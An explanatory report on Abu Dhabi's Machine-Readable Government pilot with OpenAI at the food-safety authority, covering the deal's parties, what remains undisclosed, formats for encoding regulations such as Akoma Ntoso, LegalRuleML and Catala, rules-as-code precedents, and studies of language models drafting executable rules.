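# Abu Dhabi's Machine-Readable Government initiative with OpenAI

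## The agreement and the bodies involved

Machine-Readable Government (MRG) is an initiative of the Abu Dhabi Government and OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. It puts a defined set of government policies and regulations into a form that AI systems can read and apply, so that software can help officials check whether an application for a permit or certificate meets the rules. The government of Abu Dhabi, the largest of the seven emirates in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), launched the initiative on 2 November 2026. The only pilot so far is at the Abu Dhabi Agriculture and Food Safety Authority (ADAFSA). It deals with food imports, and officials still make the final decision.

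The official statement, distributed by the state news agency WAM and included in Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), describes the pilot as "already in production". In software, that phrase means live use rather than testing, so the system is presumably handling real import applications. The statement doesn't say how many it has handled or when it started. Abu Dhabi's much larger ambition is to become the world's first "AI-native" government. Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026) is one of the few accounts to distinguish that goal from the single pilot that exists.

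Abu Dhabi bodies reached four agreements with OpenAI that day, after Crown Prince Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. One was the government agreement, MRG. ADNOC, the state oil company, agreed with OpenAI and Inception42, a subsidiary of the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, to use OpenAI's models across its operations. Mubadala, the emirate's sovereign investor, agreed with the same two companies to apply AI to investment analysis and risk assessment. Inception42 and OpenAI also signed a five-year agreement to spread OpenAI's technology through government, business and education in the UAE.

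The statement names the parties signing each of the other three agreements, but describes MRG as a launch. Stanciuc (2026), in *Altman signs four Abu Dhabi deals, from permits to Mubadala investments*, counts MRG among the signed deals. That is the natural reading, but nobody has said publicly who signed or what the document commits either side to.

### Rules for people and rules for software

A regulation is a binding rule that a public body issues, usually to fill in the detail of a broader law. A policy is a body's own, looser account of how it will handle a type of case. MRG covers some regulations and some policies. An official applies a regulation by reading the text and deciding whether it fits the facts of the application. Software can display the same text, but a program processes an ordinary document as one long string of characters, with nothing to mark where a condition begins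 or which exception belongs to it.

Suppose a rule requires imported honey to arrive with a health certificate issued no more than 60 days earlier. A machine-readable version labels the product (honey), the document (a health certificate), the limit (60 days) and the clause number. A program can then retrieve the rule reliably, but it doesn't determine whether a shipment meets it. A machine-executable version consists of instructions that return the same answer whenever the facts are the same. If the product is honey, the program looks for a certificate, subtracts its date of issue from the date of arrival, and returns "not met" if there is no certificate or the result is more than 60 days.

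Language models, such as OpenAI's GPT models, are AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and can read, write and answer questions in ordinary language. A language model can take the honey rule in its original wording, together with a scanned certificate, and produce an opinion on whether the shipment complies, without anyone having written instructions for honey. That makes it useful for messy paperwork. But it can also misread a clause and give a fluent explanation for the wrong reading, and it may answer the same question differently on a second try.

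The public accounts of MRG do not show which of these ADAFSA uses. The official statement mentions only "machine-readable form" and "AI-powered systems" that assist officials. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi & OpenAI Launch Machine-Readable Government Initiative* (2026) describes a system that turns written policy into "automated compliance checks", which suggests executable rules. Both descriptions fit either of two designs, which would fail in different ways. In one, a language model reads labelled text and judges each case itself. In the other, the model only extracts facts from the documents, and fixed code does the comparing.

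The statement also calls MRG a world's first. Governments including those of France and New Zealand had already worked on executable versions of some of their rules, a practice known as rules as code, so the claim depends mostly on the description of MRG as "AI-native".

### Who does what

The Department of Government Enablement (DGE) leads and governs the initiative. It mainly serves other parts of the government. Department of Government Enablement's *What we do* uses the phrase "the team behind the teams" and lists shared systems, cybersecurity and data among its tasks. DGE does not regulate food or construction itself, so for MRG it needs each regulator to hand over its rules and explain how staff apply them. Cross-government technology projects often stall over this kind of cooperation. Ruba Al Hassan, a director general at DGE, told a conference in October 2026 that the department holds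 meetings with eight government groups at which everyone agrees on the shared goal before the talks begin. Rashid (2026), in *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services*, attributed the progress to years of integrating services, backed by money and the authority to require departments to take part, which seems a better explanation than goodwill.

ADAFSA, the emirate's regulator for farming and food, hosts the pilot. *ADAFSA strengthens Abu Dhabi's food security with strategic initiatives and operational excellence* (Alzaabi, 2026) describes the agency's field inspections and regulatory oversight. No official has explained why the first pilot went there, but ADAFSA had already obtained a certification covering its use of AI in agriculture and food safety services, according to FoodNavigator-Asia's *UAE food sector embracing AI, cloud tech to drive efficiency*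 (2025). Import paperwork also repeats from shipment to shipment, which suits a first trial of automated checking.

OpenAI supplies the models, which run in data centres inside the UAE. The statement specifies GPT models for ADNOC but names no model for MRG. OpenAI is not the government's only AI supplier, although the MRG pilot may depend heavily on it. In a separate programme, the Department of Government Enablement (2026) made Microsoft 365 Copilot the standard AI tool for government employees' everyday work.

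Inception42's role is the least certain. The passage on MRG in the official statement does not mention the company, and CairoScene reports that the pilot operates "in collaboration with" it but does not describe its work. The five-year agreement pairs OpenAI's models and engineers with Inception42's applied AI work and consulting. If the pilot follows the same pattern, Inception42 probably does much of the work of adapting OpenAI's models to ADAFSA's procedures. This is an inference, and the division of labour could easily be different.

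Inception42 was already working for DGE under its earlier name, Inception. In February 2026 the Department of Government Enablement (2026) announced a partnership with the company to put AI into the government's back offices, starting with procurement and staffing. DGE expected about 25 uses of AI in procurement and at least 10 in staffing. The company changed its name later, and Campaign Middle East's *G42's Inception rebrands to Inception42* describes the change as a move from research institute to deployer of "agentic" AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks in several steps with limited supervision. CairoScene's list of planned uses for MRG includes both procurement and HR compliance, so DGE's existing relationship with the company may be influencing where the encoded rules are used next.

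G42 and OpenAI also have financial ties. G42 is a partner in Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster planned for Abu Dhabi. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes the project as the company's first partnership to help a government build its own AI capacity. MGX, an investment vehicle that G42 backs, bought shares in OpenAI in a sale that valued the company at $500 billion, according to Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*. These ties are not improper on their face, but they give the companies around the pilot an interest in one another's success, which is a reason to want an outside evaluation.

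### The emirate and the federation

Both the UAE's federal government and the emirate's own government make rules in Abu Dhabi, and MRG belongs to the emirate's government. The UAE's constitution assigns certain subjects, including defence and foreign affairs, to the federal government and leaves the rest to the emirates. Each emirate has its own ruler and administration. Abu Dhabi's administration includes an Executive Council, which the Crown Prince chairs, and departments such as DGE. Federal law prevails where an emirate's law conflicts with it.

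Food imported through Abu Dhabi has to meet both federal and ADAFSA requirements. The official statement does not specify whose "policies and regulations" the initiative has encoded, but it would be odd to leave out the federal ones. A system that checked only the emirate's rules could pass a shipment that federal rules bar, so an official would still have to check the federal rules by hand.

The federal government has its own plan for turning law into data. In January 2026 the secretariat of the federal Cabinet presented a white paper at Davos, written with the consultancy PwC and with Presight, another G42 company. UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026) describes its central idea, a "Unified Regulatory Digital Twin". This live digital copy of all the country's regulation would monitor the effects of rules and propose amendments,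 and humans would make the decision at each critical point. Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime* explains that the material in the system would be machine-readable, so that a user could describe a situation and ask which laws apply. A new Regulatory Intelligence Office is to lead the work. Middle East AI News' *UAE unveils regulatory intelligence ecosystem whitepaper* adds that the system is to link federal and local laws on one map.

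The federal project is mostly about writing and revising law, whereas MRG's pilot applies existing rules to individual applications. They still overlap. If the Cabinet's system and DGE's each hold a structured version of the same food rule, somebody has to keep the versions consistent and update both when the rule changes. The launch statement doesn't mention a connection between the two projects.

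The federal Cabinet has also set a target of using agentic AI in 50% of government services and operations, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. *Inception42, Microsoft partner to scale agentic AI from pilots to UAE operations* (Zaman, 2026) gives the deadline as two years. News coverage tends to conflate this federal target with the Abu Dhabi government's separate "AI-native" goal.

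### The digital strategy and the "AI-native" goal

MRG is part of the Abu Dhabi Government Digital Strategy 2025–2027, which has a budget of AED 13 billion (about $3.5 billion). The Department of Government Enablement (DGE) carries it out with the rest of the emirate's government. The main targets, set out in DGE's *Abu Dhabi to be the world's first fully AI-native government*, are to move all government operations to sovereign cloud computing (data centres under the country's own control), digitise and automate every process, and introduce more than 200 AI solutions. DGE expects the strategy to add over AED 24 billion to the emirate's economy by 2027 and create more than 5,000 jobs.

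Officials use "AI-native" in several senses. For Ahmed Hisham Al Kuttab, DGE's chairman, it means building AI into all government systems so that the government acts before people ask. Wesam Lootah, a director general at DGE, explains it through "domain rewiring", the department's term for taking a whole area of work and asking what it would look like if it were built today using AI. Al Hassan gave the example of a resident who tells the government's app once that it may renew a car registration and can then "forget about it". All three describe designing a service around AI from the start, rather than the usual practice of adding AI to an existing procedure. Progress on the cloud and automation targets can be measured, but there does not seem to be a test for when a whole government has become AI-native, so it will be hard to judge whether the 2027 deadline has been met.

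The app in Al Hassan's example is TAMM, Abu Dhabi's single online platform for public services. CairoScene counts more than 1,200 public and private services on it, and Fast Company Middle East reports over 3.3 million users. Its AutoGov feature, introduced in October 2025, handles routine tasks such as licence renewals and bill payments for residents who opt in. When the Department of Government Enablement (2025) previewed the current version of TAMM, it already promised AI for "routine approvals and compliance checks". MRG looks like a more ambitious attempt at the same function, since a permit may depend on dozens of provisions, with exceptions, that lawyers drafted for human readers, whereas renewing a registration depends on a few fixed conditions that are easy to program.

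Another difference is that AutoGov acts for residents who need something from the government, while MRG helps the officials who have to decide. CairoScene reports that MRG will connect to TAMM. If that happens, the same government could run both the software that submits a routine request and the software that checks it.

CairoScene ends its list of planned MRG uses by saying that "use cases" are active across 40 government entities, which could suggest that MRG has already spread that far. The figure almost certainly refers to AI of every kind, since DGE had reported over 100 AI uses in more than 40 entities in September 2025, before MRG launched. The promised time savings also need context. Essaid (2026), in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*, reported that the partnership began early in 2026 and that processing would shrink from days to minutes. Al Kuttab had already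 told Fast Company Middle East that AI and staff working together had cut the time for some requests, such as approving a business licence, from days or weeks to a few minutes. Any saving from MRG would have to be measured against services that are already partly automated, and no one has released such a measurement.

### What the parties have not published

Nearly all public knowledge of MRG goes back to one official statement. Stanciuc and Free Press Journal both attribute their accounts to the Abu Dhabi Media Office, and Gulf News carries the state agency's text. CairoScene adds the most detail but gives no source for it, and it may have drawn on a longer release. As of early December 2026, the following had not surfaced in the coverage, though some of it may exist in documents that the parties keep to themselves:

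- The contract between the government and OpenAI, including how long it runs and who is liable for a wrong assessment. The five-year term belongs to the separate agreement with Inception42.
- The price. The AED 13 billion covers the whole digital strategy, and MRG's share of it is unknown.
- The technical format of the encoded rules, and with it the answer to whether software executes them or a language model reads them.
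- The list of regulations in the "defined set", or even how many there are.
- The model that the pilot uses, and what happens to the encoded rules and past results when OpenAI replaces that model.
- Any evaluation: how many applications the system has assessed, how often it was wrong, how often officials disagreed with it, and how long the same work took before.
- A timetable for extending MRG beyond food imports.

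Of these, the list of regulations would probably be the easiest to release, since regulations are normally public. If the government released the encoded versions with it, importers and their lawyers could compare them with the originals.

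## Forms in which a regulation can be made machine-readable

The parties have not disclosed MRG's technical format. Of the undisclosed details, it would explain the most about the initiative, because it determines how much of a rule software can apply without human judgement. The four plausible forms, from least to most formal, are ordinary clauses that a language model can search, text in the Akoma Ntoso standard, rules in the related LegalRuleML standard, and executable code. A government can keep the same regulation in more than one form.

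An invented rule makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a food regulation contains this article:

> Article 12
> (1) A chilled food may enter only if at least half of its shelf life remains on arrival.
> (2) Paragraph (1) does not apply to food for re-export.

A chilled cheese made on 1 March and expiring on 29 June has a shelf life of 120 days. It arrives on 10 May with 50 days left, or 41.7%, and fails because it needed 60. To pass, it had to arrive by 30 April. Article 12 does not bar the same cheese if the importer plans to ship it on to another country.

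### Indexed clauses

The quickest option is to leave the wording alone and make it easy to search. Software splits the regulation at its numbering, so that articles 12(1) and 12(2) become separate passages, and stores each one with its number, the regulation's title and a date. It usually also computes an embedding for each passage, which is a long list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning, so that passages about similar things get similar numbers. When an official asks about the cheese, the software finds the passages closest to the question and passes them, along with the shipping documents, to a language model, which writes an answer.

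This setup can respond to almost any question in ordinary language, including questions nobody anticipated, such as whether a vacuum-packed smoked fish counts as chilled. But the model has to calculate that 50 out of 120 is less than half, or call a calculator, and the index does not ensure that it does so correctly.

Splitting a regulation can also separate a rule from its exception. Article 12(2) mentions neither chilled food nor shelf life, so a search about a cheese with 50 days left could easily return article 12(1) without it. The model would then reject a re-export shipment while quoting a real clause accurately. Real statutes present the same problem. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) works through section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code, which exempts some of the profit from selling a home. A later paragraph cancels the whole exemption for anyone who already used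 it in the previous two years, so a reader who stops before that paragraph gets the wrong answer. It helps to keep each article in one piece or to give the model the entire regulation, which current models can usually take in at once. Neither helps much if the exception is in a different regulation that the search didn't find.

Testing takes more work than updating the text. When the regulator amends article 12, someone can replace the passage and update the index in minutes. But nobody has written down the logic of the rule, so the only way to learn whether the system still handles re-exports properly is to run a set of known cases through it and read the answers. Somebody has to repeat these tests whenever the model changes, even if the law stays the same.

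### Akoma Ntoso

Akoma Ntoso is a standard for marking up laws, parliamentary records and judgments in XML, a format that wraps labels around pieces of text. It grew out of a United Nations project for African parliaments, and the standards body OASIS adopted it in 2018. In slightly simplified form, article 12 would look like this:

```
<article eId="art_12">
  <num>12</num>
  <paragraph eId="art_12__para_1">
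    <num>(1)</num>
    <content><p>A chilled food may enter only if at least half
    of its shelf life remains on arrival.</p></content>
  </paragraph>
  <paragraph eId="art_12__para_2">
    <num>(2)</num>
    <content><p><ref href="#art_12__para_1">Paragraph (1)</ref>
    does not apply to food for re-export.</p></content>
  </paragraph>
</article>
```

The editor has left the wording unchanged but has added a permanent identifier for each paragraph and a working link from paragraph (2) to paragraph (1). The file can also hold the date each version took effect. It can treat the Arabic and English texts as two expressions of one law, which would be useful in Abu Dhabi.

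With this file, software can show what article 12 required on 10 May, even if the regulator has amended it since. It can also list every provision that refers to article 12, so that a drafter who wants to raise the minimum from half to two-thirds knows which other provisions to check. It can't determine whether the cheese may enter. The markup records that one paragraph refers to another, but not that paragraph (2) is an exception. A paragraph that added a further duty would be marked up in the same way.

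An editor produces the file from the final text. Legal numbering is regular enough for software to do most of the labelling, so the editor mainly checks the links and dates. Maintaining the file is similar clerical work, and it takes even less work if the drafters write in a program that produces Akoma Ntoso from the start. Unlike LegalRuleML, Akoma Ntoso doesn't require anyone to decide what the law means, so two competent editors should produce nearly identical files.

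### LegalRuleML

LegalRuleML, which OASIS adopted in 2021, records what a provision does, whereas Akoma Ntoso records where it is in the text. An analyst decides whether the provision imposes an obligation, prohibits something, permits something or defines a term. The analyst then separates its conditions from its consequence and links the result to the source, for example through an Akoma Ntoso identifier.

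People already use looser versions of this idea. *Recent Rulemakings Reviewed* (Leahey, 2026) draws monthly statistics from a database that breaks new US federal rules into single duties. Each duty has an actor, such as an importer, a term such as "must" or "may not", and an action. These three parts are enough to count duties, but they leave no separate place for an exception like the one in article 12(2).

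LegalRuleML does have a place for it. The XML is long, but its content for article 12 would come to roughly this:

- Rule A, from article 12(1): if a food is chilled and less than half of its shelf life remains on arrival, its entry is prohibited.
- Rule B, from article 12(2): if a food is for re-export, its entry is permitted.
- Override: rule B prevails over rule A.

If the cheese arriving on 10 May is for local sale, only rule A's conditions hold, so its entry is prohibited. If it is for re-export, the conditions of both rules hold, and the override determines which rule applies. Without the override, a reasoning program would have no basis for choosing between the prohibition and the permission, and a cautious program would conclude neither. The order of the two rules in the file makes no difference.

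However, rule B contains a mistake that is easy to make. Article 12(2) only exempts re-exported food from the shelf-life test, but rule B permits that food to enter. If another article requires a health certificate, rule B gives a re-exported cheese without one a permission that no legislator granted. LegalRuleML has a type of rule for this, called a defeater, which blocks another rule's conclusion without establishing the opposite. Rewritten as a defeater, rule B stops article 12(1) from barring the cheese without affecting the certificate requirement.

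People can use a file like this to find out which duties an importer of chilled food has, which exceptions exist, and which provision prevails. The file can also store two competing interpretations of the same provision and record who proposed each. To decide about the cheese, a separate reasoning program has to read the file and receive the facts that the food is chilled and has 50 of its 120 days left.

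The main expense in writing formal rules is experts' time. Someone has to read every provision closely enough to catch errors like the one in rule B, and recheck the overrides whenever an exception is added. A language model could draft much of this, but it could just as easily make the same error. Few people know both the law and formal logic, which is probably one reason legislatures have adopted Akoma Ntoso much more widely than LegalRuleML.

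### Executable code and Catala

Catala is a programming language that Merigoux and colleagues designed, with lawyers, for statutes that amount to calculations, such as tax and benefit rules. The programmer copies in a paragraph of the law, writes the code for it directly underneath, and moves on to the next paragraph. A compiler then translates the whole file into an ordinary program that other software can call. In a simplified version of Catala's notation, the core of article 12 would be:

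```
# Article 12(1)
definition passes_article_12 equals
  2 * days_remaining >= days_total

# Article 12(2)
exception definition passes_article_12
  under condition for_re_export
  consequence equals true
```

Elsewhere in the file, the programmer would restrict this to chilled food and define `days_remaining` as the time from arrival to expiry and `days_total` as the time from manufacture to expiry. For the cheese, twice 50 is 100, which is less than 120, so the answer is false. If `for_re_export` is true, the answer is true.

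Even this small rule leaves open whether the first day of each period counts. If it doesn't, cheese that arrived on 1 May and expired on 30 June would have 60 of 121 days left, or 49.6%, and would fail. If it does, the cheese would have 61 of 122 days left, which is exactly half, and would pass. An official might settle this by habit without noticing, but a programmer has to choose, and ideally would get the regulator to choose. Merigoux and colleagues met the same problem with the "2 years" for which a seller must have owned and lived in the home. Catala deliberately had no built-in year for measuring durations, so they had to write 730 days, relying on a separate tax regulation.

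#### Rule first, exception second

Lawyers usually write the general rule first and the exceptions after it. Many programs test cases in order and stop at the first one that fits, so the programmer has to list the exceptions first. A program that followed the original order of article 12 would apply article 12(1) and reject the cheese for having too little shelf life before reaching the exception. Putting the exception first fixes this, but the code then no longer follows the order of the text, and it becomes harder to check as exceptions accumulate, some of them exceptions to other exceptions.

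In Catala the word `exception` sets the priority, so the code can stay in the order of the law. If the programmer forgets the word, two definitions apply to a re-exported cheese and neither outranks the other. The program then halts with an error, even if the cheese has plenty of shelf life and both definitions would give the same answer. Only one definition applies to cheese for local sale, so the program would still process it normally, and test cases without any re-exports would not reveal the mistake. Still, halting is much safer than applying one definition without warning, and the cause of a conflict is sometimes a flaw in the law itself.

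#### What the code costs to write and check

The main expense in encoding a law is labor; computing time is negligible. Merigoux and colleagues encoded the French family benefits, and the compiled program took half a millisecond per household. The benefits come from 27 articles of the social security code plus various executive orders, and the encoding ran to about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law. For section 121 of the US tax code, four two-hour sessions with specialist tax lawyers covered about 15% of the section, although that part contained the most important exceptions. Merigoux and colleagues thought a small team could encode the whole US tax code in a few years, which seems optimistic at that pace.

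The effort does turn up errors. After coding the family benefit rules, the team compared their program with the code behind the French government's online calculator and found that the calculator lacked a special rule for families with one child in the overseas territories. The calculator's maintainers corrected it.

It is less clear that lawyers can catch errors by reading code. In a small study, 18 law students with no programming experience read the Catala version of part of section 121, in which the researchers had deliberately reversed a comparison sign. After a question session, seven students were ready to certify that the code did exactly what the law required, but only two of them had spotted the reversed sign. Merigoux and colleagues found this very encouraging after a two-hour introduction, but the other five would have approved a faulty program. In article 12, the same error would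 admit the cheese with 50 days left and reject one with 100. Test cases would expose it at once, so whoever signs off encoded rules needs them as well as a lawyer's reading.

The researchers recommend that a lawyer and a programmer write Catala code together, partly because of what they heard in interviews at a French administration. Its legal staff wrote a long specification in prose, and its programmers coded from that, often without reading the statute. The programmers then spent hours on the phone with the lawyers clearing up ambiguities. DGE could end up with the same arrangement if it encodes ADAFSA's rules without working closely with ADAFSA's staff.

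#### What happens when the law changes

*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes how a team at Imperial College London turned most of a 1981 citizenship law into rules in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. One student, Fariba Sadri, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages into around 500 rules in two months in 1983, without legal help.

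Adding a provision was easy at first. Once there were hundreds of rules, even a small change could mean rewriting many of them, and whether it did was "largely a matter of luck". For example, the early rules treated being someone's parent as a permanent fact. But a man counted as the father only of his legitimate children, and the team later reached a section under which a child becomes legitimate if the parents marry after the birth. A man could therefore become the child's father after the birth, so every rule that mentioned parenthood had to include a date.

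A change to article 12 could also require changes to other rules. The code above treats `for_re_export` as a fixed fact about a shipment. If importers may decide after the cheese arrives to sell it locally, the fact needs a date, and every other rule that uses the fact must take that date into account. Catala's layout would help the programmer find the code for article 12 when the regulator amends it, but the programmer would still have to change the other rules.

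Missing information is hard to encode. Sergot and colleagues mostly assumed that a statement was false if the program could not prove it. That usually suits exceptions. If the papers don't mention re-export, the program assumes that the cheese is for local sale and rejects it, and the importer can reverse the result by supplying the evidence. But the Act makes an abandoned newborn a citizen unless someone shows that the conditions were not met. The same approach denied citizenship to a baby whose parents were unknown, the opposite of the result the Act requires. A food import program that treats "no laboratory result" as "no contamination" would err in the other direction and pass food that nobody has tested.

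Some terms can't be turned into code. The Act requires "good character" in places without defining it, so the program's answer was that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. Food rules have similar terms, such as "suitable packaging". Executable code has to leave these to an official or a language model, so a purely executable version of a food regulation would probably have gaps.

### Which forms fit the announcement

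Besides the "automated compliance checks", CairoScene reports two features relevant to the format, a common structure for the regulations and links from results to the clauses behind them. The official text in Gulf News confirms only the links, where it promises that each assessment can be traced to the governing rule.

| Form | Common format | Automated checks | Links to clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
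| Indexed clauses | Only the labels; the content stays free text | Through a language model's judgement | Yes, but the model picks the clause |
| Akoma Ntoso | Yes | No | Supplies the identifiers |
| LegalRuleML | Yes | With a separate reasoning program | Yes, for each rule |
| Catala or similar code | Yes, if every department uses one language | Yes | Yes, if the program logs the clauses it used |

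Executable code fits the description best. Catala's interpreter can already log which part of the statute each step of a calculation is based on. LegalRuleML with a reasoning program would fit nearly as well. Akoma Ntoso doesn't fit on its own, though it would be a sensible base for the other forms.

But indexed clauses and a language model with good instructions would also fit, if a model's assessment counts as a "check". This version is the fastest to build and makes the most use of OpenAI's products. Fixed code combined with a model that reads the documents would probably suit food imports best, but that isn't evidence that ADAFSA uses it. The format is unpublished, and a single encoded article would be enough to identify it.

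### The "world's first" claim

The official text describes MRG as "the world's first AI-native Machine-Readable Government initiative". How accurate that claim is depends on which parts of the description have to be new.

Software that applies official rules to individual cases and links the results to specific clauses has existed for about four decades, so neither capability would be new in Abu Dhabi's initiative. The Imperial College program could determine whether a person was a British citizen on a given date. It asked for the facts it needed, explained on request why it was asking, and reported the section of the Act that gave the answer. Tiscornia (1995), in *The Legal Applications of Logic Programming*, called it one of the first and best-known projects of its kind and noted that others followed, mostly in Europe.

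Sergot and colleagues built the program as an experiment, not as a government system, and tested it on only a limited number of cases. By the end of 1983 they had about 150 of the rules running on a small computer, and in January 1984 they showed the program to Home Office officials who had helped to draft the Act. COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, classes it as a proof of concept in its review, *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)*.

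New South Wales is a more awkward precedent for Abu Dhabi because its government did the encoding and put the result into public use. The *Community Gaming Regulation 2020* (2020) sets the conditions under which charities, clubs and businesses may run lotteries, bingo and trade promotions, and took effect on 1 July 2020. About three months later the state released a coded version, which Digital NSW claimed only as an Australian first. It was built on OpenFisca, open-source rules software that developers in France and New Zealand had also used. According to Digital NSW's *An Australian first NSW translating rules as code to make compliance easy*, the state published the code alongside the prose, which remains the text that its Parliamentary Counsel certifies, and let other software connect to the code.

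The public mainly used the code through a questionnaire on a government website. iTnews' *NSW govt makes its first regulation machine-readable* reported that organisers answered questions about a planned game to learn whether the rules allowed it and whether it needed official authorisation. Other agencies could encode their own regulations on the same platform, and companies could build the rules into their own systems. This already covers much of what Abu Dhabi has announced, including a common format, automated checks and a plan to extend them across departments.

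AustLII, a free legal information service run by two Sydney law faculties, encoded the same regulation. It announced in *Smart AI* that it had built a demonstration version within 24 hours of hearing about the state's. AustLII was still testing the program, so the 24 hours is evidence of how quickly a short regulation can be drafted as code, but not of how much work a reliable version takes. The code reads almost like English. In AustLII's *Community Gaming Regulation 2020 (NSW)* (2020), each rule carries the number of the provision it comes from, and the program can cite that provision when a user asks why it needs a fact. AustLII thinks lawyers can write this sort of code themselves, but Merigoux and colleagues doubt that they can when the code has to run reliably for years.

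The Australian federal government did similar work until shortly before Abu Dhabi's launch, in an 18-month trial of rules as code that ended in late 2025 (GovCMS, *Turning policy in to logic*). Supporting decisions was already an accepted purpose of such code. GovCMS's *Rules as Code (RaC)* lists it alongside powering digital services and testing how rules work in practice.

The remaining term, "AI-native", does distinguish MRG from the New South Wales project. The state's team translated its rules by hand, and a slide in OpenFisca NSW's *Rules as Code* lists AI and machine learning first among the things the team was not doing, followed by judgements and "Automatic Anything". The questionnaire also advised organisers about their plans before any official was involved, whereas MRG assesses applications awaiting an official's decision.

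Read narrowly, the claim would be that Abu Dhabi is the first government to run a central programme in which AI systems apply encoded rules to live applications and officials decide on the results. That may be true, and none of these precedents contradicts it, but nobody has published a survey of other governments that would establish it. The claim is also more about how a government uses its rules than about the rules themselves. If the ADAFSA pilot turns out to run on indexed clauses, its rules would be less formal than the ones New South Wales published in 2020, and only the language model that reads them would be new.

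## Using language models to convert regulations into rules

If the ADAFSA pilot uses executable rules, a language model probably drafted at least some of them, since OpenAI is the supplier. Abu Dhabi has not disclosed who wrote them or how. Encoding regulations by hand is slow, and the OECD's *Consultation on the digital provision of law* (2026) suggests that AI may let governments convert and maintain rules on a scale that used to be difficult.

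A careful team would start by collecting the texts in force and splitting them into provisions. It would then work out the definitions and cross-references, draft each rule as code and write test cases. Lawyers and the officials who apply the rules would review the result, and the team would repeat the process after each amendment. People can also draft the rules without a model. *Machina Pauliana* (2026), a system for Dutch insolvency law, uses handwritten Catala rules and relies on a language model only to supply the inputs.

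Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, which a team at Georgetown University published in March 2025, is an early and unusually detailed trial. The team ran four experiments on the rules for two US benefit programmes, SNAP (help with buying food) and Medicaid (health cover for people on low incomes), in seven states. It mostly used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The best models are now much more capable, so the scores are out of date, but many of the errors came from problems that a better model doesn't remove.

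### Collecting the texts in force

The team needs every regulation, annex and amendment that applies, with dates. In the US, finding these documents took work. The states' manuals ran from 41 to 1,395 pages, and the shortest left out the sections on income and resources. Georgia published each section as a separate PDF. California's Medicaid plan included scanned pages with revoked policy crossed out in pen, and software that extracts only the words could easily treat the crossed-out text as current.

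The Georgetown team tested GPT-4o with and without access to the SNAP manuals. It gave the model a template of rules to fill in, such as the income limit for each family size, and compared the answers with values the researchers had extracted by hand for three states. Without the manuals, the model got none of the income or asset limits right, but it did much better on citizenship and work requirements, which are largely the same across the country. When it could search the manuals, it filled in nearly everything correctly. One of the few errors concerned Georgia's certification period, the time before a household has to renew its benefits. The relevant passage was missing from the collection, and the model took a wrong answer from the text it had received.

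Newer models have the same weakness. In *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, Bae (2026) had four models write programs that decide whether a South Korean company counted as a small or medium-sized enterprise on a given date. The answer depends on a statute, a decree, its annexes and its addenda, the provisions at the end of an amending law that govern the transition. One addendum let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep the status until 31 March 2018, even if they exceeded the new limits. When Claude Opus 5.5 received a set of provisions that included this addendum, its programs agreed with 93.5% of the covered companies' own reports for 2015, compared with 34.8% when it received only the main articles.

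Food rules have similar clauses. A new labelling requirement might let importers use up old packaging for six months. If the team collects the requirement without that clause, the program will reject shipments that the law allows, and nothing in the code will look wrong.

### Provisions, definitions and cross-references

Splitting a text can separate a condition from the group it applies to. When the Georgetown team asked for Georgia's SNAP eligibility criteria, GPT-4o listed an age of 53 to 59 and voluntary enrolment in a work programme, which appear to come from narrower rules about work. The answer got the lowest possible score for accuracy, completeness and relevance.

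Omissions were more common than false statements. On the team's scale, the average accuracy of answers about SNAP ranged from 83% to 97% across six states, but completeness ranged from 35% to 63%. Two people who were not experts in state policy did the scoring, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Omissions matter more in code than in a summary, because a program that lacks one exemption will reject everyone who needs that exemption to qualify.

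Next, the team has to connect each term to its definition and each reference to its target. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) lists nested dependencies and references between paragraphs among the difficulties of turning legal text into structured code. Markup makes this easier. In an experiment on Dutch environmental permits, *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (Graus, 2026) used links already in the law's XML to find articles that other articles mention. This raised the number of article references from 316 to 343. The method covered only links within the same act, and a food regulation may well take its definitions from another act.

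When a language model lacks a definition for a term, it tends to supply its own. *Know Your Limits* (2026) reports that the most common error of language models in legal reasoning was to treat a question as settled when the text had left it open. Formal solvers, which use only what someone has written down, instead left too many cases undecided. Undecided cases are inconvenient, but officials can see them. To make the model's assumptions visible too, the team can require it to list every term it could not trace to a definition, although the list may be incomplete.

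### Drafting the rule

For its coding experiment, the Georgetown team chose one small task, which was to determine whether a SNAP applicant in Georgia has to register for work. The researchers gave GPT-4o an excerpt that they had checked for completeness and tried three ways of getting a Python program out of it:

- A short request produced code that recognised many of the conditions. But the rule for 16- and 17-year-olds used a `school_status` value that the program had never asked for, so it stopped with an error.
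- Detailed instructions told the model to list the inputs, define how they relate and cover unusual cases. This produced the best code, though it was only partly correct. It also wrote thresholds directly into the program, where they are harder to update.
- In the third version, the model summarised the policy, turned the summary into an outline of the program, and turned the outline into code. The summary left out two exemptions for people aged 51 to 59. The outline exempted every carer, when the policy covers only those looking after a child under six or an incapacitated person. The final program did not run.

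Each stage carried over the mistakes of the one before and added new ones, although the team had expected the staged approach to reduce errors. A reviewer therefore has to compare every stage with the regulation itself, because an outline can perfectly match a faulty summary.

Graus tested a task closer to ADAFSA's work. The Dutch government runs a website where people can check whether an activity, such as putting up a wind turbine, needs a permit or a notification. Experts wrote the decision tables behind it. Graus had GPT-5.1 recreate 95 of these decision models from the legal text, five times with each of four kinds of prompt, for 1,900 attempts in total. On average, the generated versions gave the same answer as the official ones in 51–53% of test scenarios.

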